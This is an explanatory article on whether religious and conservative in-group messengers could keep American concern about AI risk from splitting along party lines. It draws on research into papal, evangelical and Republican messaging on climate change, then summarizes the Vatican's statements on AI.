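# Religious leaders and conservative figures as in-group messengers on AI risk

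## In-group messengers and how an issue becomes partisan

An in-group messenger is a speaker whom an audience counts as a member of its own religious, political or social group. Several have warned American conservatives and religious believers about artificial intelligence (AI), including the Vatican, evangelical Protestant leaders and American right-populists, who set ordinary people against corporate and political elites. The best known of these populists on AI is Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the podcast *War Room*.

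Much of the interest in these speakers comes from the politics of climate change. Republicans and Democrats held similar views on the issue until the late 1990s, then split. People who want governments to act on AI hope that a warning from a pastor or a populist broadcaster will reach listeners who would discount it from a scientist or a Democrat. They argue that if enough of these figures speak early enough, concern about AI need not become confined to one party.

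### What the warnings are about

"AI risk" is a loose label for different concerns. Some warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. The usual fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Other warnings are about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Someone who believes God made human beings as they are may object to transhumanism even if every machine works as intended.

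The label "AI risk" also covers lost jobs, harm to children from chatbots, the use of AI in war, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. A congregation can agree with a sermon on chatbots and children and have no opinion about superintelligence. Evidence that a messenger changed an audience's views on one of these concerns is therefore weak evidence that the messenger could do the same on the others.

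### Who belongs to which group

Whether a speaker is in-group depends on the audience. The pope is in-group for Catholics but not for evangelicals, who are Protestants and do not recognize papal authority, though many would grant that he is a fellow Christian and an ally on abortion. Bannon is in-group for Trump's political base, but many other conservatives, including free-market Republicans, do not consider him one of their own.

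These boundaries can shift with the setting. Fielding and Hornsey (2016), in *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors*, describe social identities as fluid. The same person may be a Texan, a Baptist, a Republican and a parent, and the situation affects which identity is most prominent. An outsider can therefore appeal to an identity they share with the audience. In one experiment they cite, a scientist giving people information about recycled water, a touchy subject, stressed that she lived in their region. Those who identified strongly with the region became more supportive. A pope who addressed evangelicals as fellow Christians, or as parents, would be trying something similar.

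### Why people credit their own

Shared values are the most obvious reason in-group messengers persuade people. Fielding and Hornsey report that people judge members of their own group to be more likable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than outsiders, and that this judgment can outweigh the content of the message. In one experiment they describe, committed Democrats and Republicans considered identical welfare policies. Each side found a policy much less moral and acceptable when it believed the other party had proposed it.

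A messenger's perceived motive also matters. A warning usually carries some criticism, and people are sensitive to criticism from outsiders, which the psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls the intergroup sensitivity effect. Australians in his research reacted defensively when foreigners criticized Australia, and UQ News (2004), the University of Queensland's news service, reported that they were just as defensive when the foreigner had lived and worked there for years. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, by Hornsey and Imani, attributes the insider's advantage to perceived intent, because Australians saw a compatriot's criticism as an attempt to be constructive.

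A Dutch experiment suggests that people agree more with messengers who criticize their own side, and that belonging to the audience's group is not enough by itself. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, gave 808 ethnic Dutch people a story about a man who had hung a poster in a window in Gouda. The man had either a Dutch name, Johan Kok, or a Middle Eastern one, Yusuf Hamdi, and the poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for the problems over taking refugees in. Readers rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the average was below the midpoint in all four cases. When the poster blamed the Dutch, agreement averaged 3.75 for Kok and 2.92 for Hamdi. When it blamed refugees, agreement was slightly lower for Kok, at 2.96, than for Hamdi, at 3.21.

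On AI, a pastor who tells churchgoers that they rely too heavily on chatbots is criticizing from inside the group, as is a Trump supporter who says that Trump has AI policy wrong, whereas a populist who attacks technology executives is criticizing someone else's group. Listeners may still trust the populist because they share values or enemies, but the Dutch result gives no reason to expect the advantage that insiders get. Adelman and Verkuyten cite earlier work in which that advantage disappeared once the critic seemed only weakly connected to the group, so opponents could try to discredit an insider by questioning those ties.

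Agreeing with an outsider can look like disloyalty, so someone who privately worries about AI may keep quiet at church or at a party meeting if the worry sounds like something the other side would say. They risk much less disapproval by agreeing with a respected insider.

Group loyalty may explain less of people's reactions to messengers than it appears to. Cruz and Carpenter (2024), in *The Roles of Identity- and Belief-Driven Motivated Reasoning and Source Credibility*, note a rival account, in which apparently partisan reactions result from people trying to work out which sources are accurate. On this account, belonging to the audience's group helps a speaker only to the extent that it makes the speaker believable.

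### Elite cues and cross-pressure

An elite cue is a public position that a leader takes and that followers use as a shortcut to their own opinion. "Elite" here means people whose views get public attention, whether or not they are wealthy. The political scientist John Zaller gave the idea its standard form in a 1992 book. He restated it in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), writing that citizens face a confusingly large number of issues and that many of them offer opinions based on the positions of the political figures they most trust. He wrote that these figures are mostly party leaders but can also include others, such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh or the singer Bono.

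*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, reviews earlier research and lists three conditions under which leaders' cues work better: the issue is complex, the person knows or cares little about politics, and the leader seems to hold similar beliefs. AI is plainly complex, and many voters know or care little about politics. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may already be a cue, since Axios (2026) suggested that it was reassuring some Republicans. But people sometimes form opinions without a cue. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* points to the months before the Iraq war, when opinion did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicted.

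The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, an essay on how climate opinion split, distinguishes in-party cue taking, where people follow their own leaders, from out-party cue taking, where they move away from the other side's leaders. An elite cue is therefore different from an in-group messenger. A pastor unknown outside one county is an in-group messenger to the congregation but hardly an elite. A Democratic senator who warns about AI sends Republicans an elite cue, which may make them less worried.

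People are cross-pressured when two of their loyalties, such as church and party, pull them toward opposite opinions. A Catholic Republican would feel this if the pope called for strict limits on AI and Republican leaders called for none. In *Cross Pressure*, an encyclopedia article on the concept, Pinner describes three possible responses. The person may lose interest in the question, commit more strongly to one side and shut out the other, or weigh the alternatives carefully and perhaps reach a new view. Pinner found no theory or data that could predict which response a person would have. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* reports that conservative Catholics took a version of the second course on climate, lowering their view of the pope's credibility on the subject.

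Catholics may have more room to differ with their party than this suggests. Their church opposes abortion and favors social justice, so its agenda overlaps with each major party's. *Are Catholics Uniquely Cross-Pressured?* raises the possibility that this overlap makes voting for either party feel legitimate rather than uncomfortable. Cross-pressure also requires two opposing pulls, and where a party has no settled position on AI, a bishop or pastor who speaks about it isn't contradicting the party.

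### Concern is one thing, sorting another

In partisan sorting, opinion on an issue comes to line up with party membership. This is easy to confuse with a change in overall concern, and two invented countries show the difference. In both, voters are split evenly between two parties, and 60% of all voters are concerned about AI.

| | Party X concerned | Party Y concerned | National average | Partisan gap |
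|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenland | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Splitland | 85% | 35% | 60% | 50 points |

A national poll that ignored party would find the same results in both countries, but their politics would differ. In Evenland, a lawmaker from either party who votes to regulate AI has the support of most of that party's voters. In Splitland, a Party Y lawmaker who does the same goes against 65% of that party's voters, and a law that Party X passes alone may be repealed after the next change of government. In *Party Sorting and Democratic Politics*, Fiorina describes the general result in the United States, where party elites stand far apart, feel more animosity toward each other, have less common ground and are more likely to end up in gridlock.

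Evenland could turn into Splitland if voters changed their minds to match their party, but it could also happen if they kept their views and switched parties. Suppose each party has 100 voters, 60 of them concerned about AI. If 25 concerned voters leave Y for X and 25 unconcerned voters go the other way, X will have 85 concerned voters and Y will have 35, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Downey, in *Polarization and partisan sorting*, compares this to students choosing between basketball and wrestling, where the basketball players end up taller on average although no one has grown. Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, argues that much of the change in American politics since the 1970s was of this general kind, with liberals and conservatives moving between the parties and only a small minority of voters becoming more extreme. On AI, voters seem more likely to change their minds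 to match their party, since few people would yet switch parties over it.

Average concern and partisan sorting can also change independently. If a campaign moved concern in Evenland from 60% in both parties to 90% in one and 50% in the other, the national average would rise to 70%, but the parties would be 40 points apart. If concern fell to 30% in both parties, there would be no gap, but concern would be low. An in-group messenger who wants lasting action on AI has to keep average concern high without letting the parties divide.

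American AI policy began with relatively little partisan division. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed AI bills through several legislatures. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation, though only about 2% of the offices they approached replied. People had not yet settled on how to define AI as a problem or formed camps around it, so backers of AI policy could steer it toward less divisive topics. The researchers say this has since become harder because AI became tied to issues the parties already fight over, lobbying grew more coordinated, and stronger proposals replaced mild ones.

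### From a statement to an opinion or a law

The path from a speech to a changed opinion or law has several steps, and it can break at any of them.

1. The messenger says something. The choice of problem and remedy counts here, because a call to protect children and a call for a new federal agency invite different reactions from the same conservative audience.
2. The audience hears it, or fails to. Few Catholics will read an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope. Most will learn of it, if at all, from a priest, a news story or a commentator who already has an opinion.
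3. The audience judges the speaker, asking in effect whether this is one of us and whether the motive is good. Someone under cross-pressure may find it easier to think less of the speaker than to change an opinion.
4. Rival leaders answer. If a party's own leaders contradict the messenger, followers have two in-group cues to choose between. If those leaders split or stay silent, the messenger has an easier time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Principle 6* quotes scholars who expect group identity to matter relatively little when citizens see people of diverse values on both sides of a debate.
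5. Opinion or law moves, or it does not. One can move without the other.

At the last step, a messenger can have influence in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. The most familiar is persuasion, in which a voter who was not worried becomes worried. A good before-and-after survey could detect this change.

An insider can also give permission, by making it safe for people to voice a concern they already hold. The best evidence for this comes from a very different subject, immigration. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area and offered them money to authorize a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Some participants first read that Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, others that Hillary Clinton had won the county; both were true. Half of each group believed that other local participants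 would see their choice. Those who had read about Clinton's win were less willing to accept the offer in public than in private. Among those who had read about Trump's win, the difference vanished, entirely because more people accepted in public. The private rate did not change, so the news had altered what people would do in front of their neighbors without changing their views.

News of a politician's local popularity shifted behavior in Pittsburgh, so applying the result to a sermon or a podcast takes some extrapolation. If the mechanism carries over, an anonymous poll on AI could miss the effect completely. It would appear when people speak up at school boards, in churches and at party meetings.

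The remaining route is through lawmakers, and it doesn't require a change in mass opinion. Zaller, looking back on the 1992 book, accepted evidence that partisans repeat their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. The revised account gives more weight to groups organized around a particular issue, because parties need them to nominate and elect candidates. Politicians also act on opinion that they expect to surface later. Zaller's example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time showed no such commitment. Similarly, a senator who thinks that churches back home might make AI a voting issue can respond before the polls change. The messenger's image matters here too. Jacobson and colleagues argue that credible academics can keep the support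 of both parties, while advocates whom lawmakers associate with one party, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, can provoke the opposing coalition.

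## What religious and conservative messengers achieved on climate change

Most attempts to reach American conservatives on climate change through in-group messengers came after the parties had begun to split on the issue. In 2015, shortly before Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment, the Pew Research Center found that 71% of American Catholics believed in climate change, about the same share as in the general public. But Catholics were divided by party despite sharing a church. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, 62% of Catholic Democrats thought climate change was real and caused by humans, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

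The partisan gap was even wider on what the government should do. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites polling in which 83% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans wanted the president and Congress to give global warming a high or very high priority. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* reports that in polls by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of voters who were at least somewhat worried rose 16% in the decade to 2021, but only 6% among Republicans. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told the Monitor that when he first reached Congress, he knew only that Al Gore, the Democrat, wanted action on climate, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me."

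### A papal letter and its critics

Francis was the first pope to devote an encyclical to the environment. *Can Pope Francis Bridge the Political Divide over Climate Change* (Breslow, 2015), published the day the encyclical came out, described it as an attempt to get past entrenched political divisions by treating climate as a matter of faith and morality. Leo XIV has since devoted his first encyclical to AI, and it went viral, according to WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’*.

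In *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis made both factual and moral claims. He wrote that there was a very solid scientific consensus that the climate was warming, and he told Christians that protecting the natural world was not an optional part of their faith. Catholics are supposed to accept the teaching in an encyclical sincerely. But Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) point out in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States* that some of an encyclical's more specific statements can count as "prudential judgments", practical conclusions on which believers may differ. That left Catholics who disliked the pope's conclusions room to reject them.

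Some Catholic Republican politicians treated climate change as a matter of economics or science rather than religion, so that a Catholic could ignore the pope's letter with a clear conscience and they didn't have to attack him as a religious leader. Some did this before the letter came out. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said "I don't get economic policy from my bishops or my cardinals or my pope", as Climate Home News reported. Rick Santorum, a former senator, thought the church would do better to leave science to scientists and concentrate on theology and morality. Conservative commentators were less polite. Peggy Noonan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Francis was acting on unsettled science, and Rush Limbaugh called the letter's criticism of capitalism Marxist. Leaders of both parties had disagreed with popes before, but rarely in public.

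Few priests preached on the letter, and many were still saying little about it months later. In a mid-July 2015 survey by the research organization NORC, 40% of American Catholics said they knew of the letter, but only 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. Most who knew of it had heard about it elsewhere, often in news coverage that also reported the objections.

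### Whether the letter backfired

Nan Li and colleagues at Annenberg, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure the letter's effect in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016). They analyzed 1,381 phone interviews from the week before the release and 1,374 from the two weeks after it, and recruited extra Catholics for both rounds. Before the release, 16% of respondents had heard that a letter was coming. Afterward, 29% said they had heard or read something about it.

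Li's team built an index of concern from three questions: how serious climate change was, whether it was happening and people were causing it, and whether most scientists agreed that it was happening. They asked separately whether climate change would affect the poor more than other people. Overall, people who had heard of the letter were no more concerned than people who had not. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives.

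Li's team measured this pattern with an interaction, a statistic that here shows how much the relationship between political leaning and concern depended on whether people had heard of the letter. An interaction of zero would mean that liberals and conservatives were equally far apart whether or not they had heard of it. The team found -.11 for the concern index and -.09 for risk to the poor, where the minus sign means that the two sides were further apart among people who had heard of the letter. Both results were statistically significant, though the team acknowledged that effects of this size are small. Catholics and non-Catholics showed much the same pattern.

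Catholics as a group found the pope more credible on climate change than non-Catholics did. But conservative Catholics who knew of the letter rated him lower than conservative Catholics who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew of it rated him higher than those who did not. Li said in the center's press release that the letter had "backfired with conservative Catholics and non-Catholics".

The interviews are weak evidence that Francis's letter caused a backlash. Nobody assigned people at random to hear about it, so those who had heard of it may already have differed from the rest. For example, a conservative who listens to political talk radio every day is more likely to have heard of the letter than one who avoids the news, and is also more likely to have dismissed climate change years earlier. Comparing the two would suggest a backlash even if the letter had changed neither person's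 mind. The radio listener also probably heard a host attack the letter, so the host, rather than Francis, might have caused any real effect.

Li's team checked for this problem by interviewing 602 of the same people before and after the letter's release. Of these, 175 had learned of the letter in between and 270 still had not. Those who had learned of it did not become significantly more polarized about climate change, and most people's concern hardly changed. The team warned that 175 people may be too few to reveal a small effect. Conservatives again discounted the pope's credibility, although in this smaller group conservative Catholics seemed less willing to do so than other conservatives. So there is fairly good evidence that conservatives thought less of the pope as a guide on climate change, but poor evidence that the letter made them less worried about it.

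Asheley Landrum and colleagues studied the same 602 people more closely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017) summarizes their findings. Hearing of the letter had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. It changed how credible they found Francis on the subject, and people who found him more credible were readier to accept the message. The change in his credibility depended largely on political ideology. Landrum said that the pope had "excited his base", because liberals tended to raise their opinion of him and conservatives did not.

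Non-Catholics who knew of the letter found Francis more credible on climate change and the poor than non-Catholics who did not, but among Catholics there was no such difference. This fits poorly with the expectation that a pope has most influence over Catholics. The order of events is also a problem for the filter account. People may accept a message because they trust the speaker, but they may equally come to trust a speaker because they hear him express their own opinion. Two interviews per person cannot fully separate these possibilities.

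### Signs that some Catholics moved

Other surveys had more favorable results for Francis. YouGov's *Pope's encyclical on climate change may have changed some minds* (2015) reported a June poll in which some Catholics and even some Republicans had become more willing to accept that climate change was happening and that people were causing it. The shift was about as large as one that followed a January report on global temperatures by two federal science agencies. That earlier shift soon disappeared, and YouGov cautioned that this one might too.

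Schonfeld and Winter-Levy studied a longer period, using a national survey that questioned the same people in March and October 2015. They compared how much opinions changed among Catholics who went to church at least once a week and among everyone else. This avoids much of the difficulty in Li's main comparison because each person's starting opinion is known. The method assumes that, apart from the pope's intervention, nothing between March and October affected churchgoing Catholics differently from other people.

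The churchgoers became more supportive of action than the others did, and the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The survey asked whether Congress, President Obama, companies and ordinary citizens should do more or less about global warming. Two other results fell just short of significance. Weekly churchgoers became more likely to see global warming as a religious issue (p = .067). Among people who had doubted in March that it was happening, weekly Catholic churchgoers became more certain than the others that it was (p = .079). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero, so both results are suggestive at best, and the second comes from a small part of the sample.

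These estimates may be too low. Non-Catholics and less observant Catholics also heard about the letter, and their concern rose between the two interviews too. If Francis influenced them as well as churchgoers, comparing the two groups measures only the extra increase among churchgoers. But the analysis adjusted for party and treated churchgoers as one group, so much of the change could have come from Democrats. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li's finding about conservatives.

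Schonfeld and Winter-Levy then asked which of the letter's two claims had changed people's opinions. Among weekly churchgoers, those who grew more certain that the planet was warming also grew more supportive of action. Coming to see the issue as religious was a much weaker predictor of support. They conclude that the pope influenced policy opinions through the facts alone, which is surprising for a speaker whose authority is moral. But this conclusion rests on two changes that happened over the same months, and someone who came to favor action for another reason might also have become surer of the science.

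Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, used the same survey to study behavior. In spring 2015, 25% of Americans said they had boycotted a company for opposing climate action, and only 8% had contacted a legislator in support of it. By fall, people who were already worried and had heard a lot from the pope were more willing to join a campaign, and more likely to reward companies that acted on the climate, than equally worried people who had heard less. The result for boycotts was weaker, and the effect on contacting officials was not significant. The pope's message made no difference among people who had not been very concerned initially. Myers and colleagues note that public support for national climate policies had changed only slightly, even though more Americans thought of climate change as a moral issue.

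Experiments can give clearer evidence of cause, since the researcher decides who sees what. In a national sample of 1,212 adults, a brief exposure to Pope Francis led more people, particularly Republicans, to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for the problem. Results were less encouraging in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change* (Myrick and Comfort, 2019), in which 415 people read news stories about either climate change or poverty, with or without the pope. Independents had more negative attitudes and weaker intentions to act when the story featured him. Whichever topic the story was about, his appearance increased support for climate policy among Catholic Democrats and reduced it among Catholic independents. This was a backlash of sorts, but Li's account would not have led anyone to look for it first among independents.

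Landrum and Vasquez (2020) reviewed research on the pope's influence on American opinion in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*. They judged the evidence strong that conservatives and liberals had responded differently, with conservatives less concerned and less inclined to find the pope credible. They also saw signs of a small rise in concern across the whole public, which may not have lasted. Francis seems to have raised average concern slightly for a while without narrowing the partisan gap, and he may have widened it.

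### Advertisements with conservative speakers

Matthew Goldberg of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and three colleagues tested speakers chosen for a conservative audience in a field experiment, published in 2021 and described by The Journalist's Resource. They picked two congressional districts with a fairly even mix of parties, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. Within each district, they randomly assigned some ZIP codes to receive online video ads and others to receive none. The ads ran on Facebook, YouTube and other sites from July 19 to August 20, 2019, and people in the ZIP codes assigned to receive them got an average of about seven videos each.

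The four speakers were Inglis; Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank. Keys talked about military bases that rising seas were already affecting, and Inglis argued that dealing with climate change did not have to mean bigger government. Hayhoe argued that clean energy protected "our way of life", Grist reported.

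The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, half of them from the ZIP codes that had received the ads. Among the 540 Republicans in the second group, 41% of those in the advertising areas thought global warming would harm future generations, compared with 25% elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the ads also raised the importance conservatives gave the issue by 11 points, and Grist reports a 13-point rise in worry among Republicans. The Journalist's Resource gives figures for both parties on two other questions, which allow a comparison of the partisan gap with and without the ads.

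| | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads | Gap, no ads | Gap, ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% | 54 points | 53 points |
| People are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% | 57 points | 56 points |

These are large effects for a month of advertising, especially on a subject where most Republicans had heard their leaders say the opposite for years. But Democrats moved almost as far as Republicans on these two questions, although the ads were not meant for them, and the parties ended up about as far apart as before. The researchers attribute the overall result mainly to Republicans, and with samples of this size the gap could have narrowed by several points without the survey detecting it. Still, a campaign can raise concern among conservatives without narrowing the gap between the parties.

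If about 270 Republican respondents lived in each set of ZIP codes, the margin of sampling error for a simple comparison between them is roughly 8 points either way. The 16-point difference on future generations is well outside that margin, but the 7-point difference on whether warming is real is within it. The smaller difference therefore deserves less confidence on its own, although it is in the same direction as the others.

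Goldberg's team also tested the ads under favorable conditions. The company that placed the ads targeted conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, and the researchers chose mixed districts because people there meet opposing opinions more often and may be easier to persuade. They warn that the ads might have less effect in heavily Republican places. They ran the second survey straight after the campaign, so the study does not show whether the effects lasted until the next election or changed how anyone voted.

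### The speaker or the message

Conservatives may regard a general who talks about flooded bases as one of their own, unlike a typical environmental campaigner, and the general's argument also appeals to something they value. The advertising experiment changed both the speaker and the argument, so it cannot show which one mattered. If the speaker matters, campaigners on AI risk need to recruit pastors and Republicans, but if the appeal to values matters, anyone could make the argument by choosing suitable words.

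The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs isolated the effect of the speaker's identity. In their experiment, described in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, 1,341 people read a statement denying climate change and then a correction saying that scientists broadly agree it is real and caused by people. The researchers randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan climate scientists. It worked best among readers of every political affiliation when it was attributed to Republicans. The corrections also narrowed the partisan gap, which the advertisements apparently did not do.

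Democrats and independents also responded best to Republicans, so shared identity cannot fully explain the effect. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who accept climate science are taking a risk, which readers see as a sign of sincerity. This fits the Dutch experiment on criticism of one's own side, where insiders who blamed insiders won the most agreement.

A conservative source isn't automatically effective with conservatives. The one Carpenter and Cruz tested in 2021 failed with Republicans, who did not feel they had much in common with it. Its description had emphasized economic leadership, which may not have been enough to create a sense of connection. *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* (Carpenter and Cruz, 2026) instead described an organization as committed to conservative, liberal or bipartisan values, and kept the rest of the description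 and the message identical. The message was hard to sell to conservatives because it proposed a tax on meat to cut emissions from livestock. In the first of two studies, 651 people said how willing they were to promote the policy to others, both before and after the message. The second study measured attitudes toward the policy instead.

In Carpenter and Cruz's second attempt, matching the source to the audience's politics did help. The results also supported their explanation that people are more open to a proposal when they feel oneness with the source, meaning a sense of shared identity. Whether party was central to a person's self-image made no consistent difference. The contrast between the two attempts suggests that the audience has to recognize the speaker, and that a label such as "conservative" is not enough. Some other experiments, including those by Baldwin and Lammers in 2016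 and Kim and colleagues in 2021, have found no advantage from a matching source.

The evidence on values is also mixed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites work in which conservatives responded better to environmental messages about keeping nature pure than to messages about a duty not to harm it. It also cites a shopping experiment in which an environmental message on energy-efficient light bulbs made conservatives less likely to buy them. But *Green and Good* (2024), an experiment with 715 American adults, found no evidence that matching a climate message to people's moral values improved its reception or raised support for policy. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later. Participants did see messages that clashed with their values as less effective, so choosing the right values may do more to avoid putting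 people off than to persuade them.

The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for the effect of the speaker than for the effect of the wording, though the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a general talking about military bases is believable partly because generals know about them.

### Evangelical leaders and Bob Inglis

Well before Francis, in February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with a statement that climate change was real, that it would hurt the poor most, and that Christians had a duty to respond. They also asked for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions through market mechanisms. The signers were in-group messengers to American evangelicals, and included Rick Warren, the California pastor and best-selling author, and the presidents of many Christian colleges.

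The opponents of the Evangelical Climate Initiative were also evangelical leaders. James Dobson, the founder of Focus on the Family and one of the most influential figures on the Christian right, joined other prominent evangelicals in asking the National Association of Evangelicals not to take a position on global warming, arguing that believers disagreed about it. The association took no position. A rival network, later known as the Cornwall Alliance, published a reply to the initiative that questioned the science and argued that limits on emissions would hurt the poor. Evangelicals could now find leaders they trusted on both sides, and those who doubted climate change were aligned with the Republican Party.

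Eight years later, many evangelicals still explained natural disasters differently from other Americans. In a 2014 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute and the American Academy of Religion, 77% of evangelical Protestants attributed natural disasters to the biblical end times and 49% to climate change. Among all Americans, 49% attributed them to the end times and 62% to climate change. The survey doesn't show how evangelicals would have answered without the initiative. It does suggest how hard it was for a statement from 86 leaders to change minds, since a person who expects God to end the world may see little point in a law on emissions.

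Inglis told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that his son, newly old enough to vote in 2004, had threatened not to vote for him unless he cleaned up his act on the environment. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee also helped change his mind. Back in Congress, Inglis proposed a carbon tax that would return the money through lower payroll taxes. In 2010 he lost the Republican primary runoff in his district to Trey Gowdy by more than two to one. Climate was one of several grievances against him, since he had also supported the 2008 bank bailout and opposed the troop surge in Iraq, so the defeat can't be attributed to the carbon tax alone. Other Republicans could still conclude from it that supporting climate policy was politically risky.

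Inglis went on to found a group, later called republicEn, to argue for climate action among conservatives. He described the approach as speaking "the language of conservatism", and this work led to the videos in Missouri and Georgia. He had lost badly as a congressman asking Republican voters to accept a carbon tax, but he helped to change some minds when he appeared in an online video that made no specific request.

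### When party leaders answer

The most obvious difference between the messengers who succeeded and those who failed is whether anyone replied. In the experiments, people saw a speaker or a message and then answered questions, without hearing a reply. During the month of advertising, no Republican leader went on television to tell Missouri voters to ignore General Keys. Francis and the evangelical signers spoke in public, where opponents could respond, and the most damaging replies came from people who shared the audience's faith. Bush and Santorum were Catholics addressing Catholics, and Dobson was an evangelical addressing evangelicals. Their replies greatly eased the cross-pressure, because a conservative Catholic who followed Santorum could stay loyal to both church and party.

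This comparison has limits because the advertisements differed from the encyclical in other ways. They targeted persuadable people, repeated a short message several times, and featured Republicans, which Francis was not. Goldberg pointed out that the ads worked even though people saw them on Facebook among posts that could easily contradict them, so ordinary background disagreement was not enough to cancel their effect. A direct reply from a trusted leader might be enough. An experiment could test this by showing the same speaker to two groups of conservatives and letting only one group hear a party leader's reply.

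Researchers who favor trusted messengers expect them to need support from other strategies. In *Intergroup Conflict Over Climate Change*, Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues recommend them as one of five strategies, alongside reducing disinformation and silencing those who argue in bad faith. But silencing bad-faith arguers offers little help against Bush or Dobson, who were open about their views and had every right to state them.

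A messenger can also ask for less to avoid provoking a reply. John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, started a Conservative Climate Caucus in the House, which had more than 50 Republican members by the summer of 2021. Curtis told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the word "climate" alone put many conservatives off because they connected it with Gore and the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan. The caucus planned to educate colleagues and discuss possible remedies. Scientists consider it crucial to eliminate nearly all use of fossil fuels, but Curtis did not want to do this, and suggested exporting American natural gas to China to replace coal. Democrats were skeptical that the group would achieve much while Trump, who had repeatedly cast doubt on climate science, had so much influence over Republican voters. Curtis could talk about climate change and remain a Republican in good standing, but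 he asked much less of the party than Inglis had.

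## What the Vatican says about AI

By the time Pope Francis published his letter on climate, America's political parties had already taken sides on the issue. The Vatican started earlier on AI. In February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed it with the academy. The signers endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also supported new regulation of technologies that pose a high risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. But the Rome Call is voluntary, with no inspectors and no penalty for a company that breaks it.

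In his message for the Church's World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Francis went further and urged governments to agree on a binding treaty on AI. That June he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. In his speech he called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool".

One of Francis's examples at the G7 was software that helps judges decide whether to let a prisoner serve a sentence at home. The program estimates the risk of another offense from preselected types of data, which might include the prisoner's education or credit rating. Francis objected that people keep developing and can surprise us, and that a machine can't take this into account. He distinguished a machine's technical choice between options from a human decision, which involves weighing what is at stake. He asked the leaders to keep the choices of AI programs under proper human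 control and to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and the meaning of intelligence

The fullest statement on AI from Francis's papacy is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"). It is a doctrinal note, a teaching document that ranks below an encyclical. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued it with the pope's approval on January 28, 2025. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an article also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican officials had said about AI over several years. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, observed that news coverage had focused on the note's call for ethical oversight and regulation, although much of the text is about what a human being is.

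The departments argue that the word "intelligence" means different things for humans and machines. AI researchers define it functionally, so a system is intelligent if it produces results that would require intelligence from a person. In Christian tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person and is part of how God created people in his image. On this view, people think with their bodies, through relationships, and with a desire for truth that goes beyond any particular task. The departments say that a person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that a device working only with data has nothing comparable. *Holy See* (2025), from the news agency LaPresse, quotes them calling AI's computing abilities "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind".

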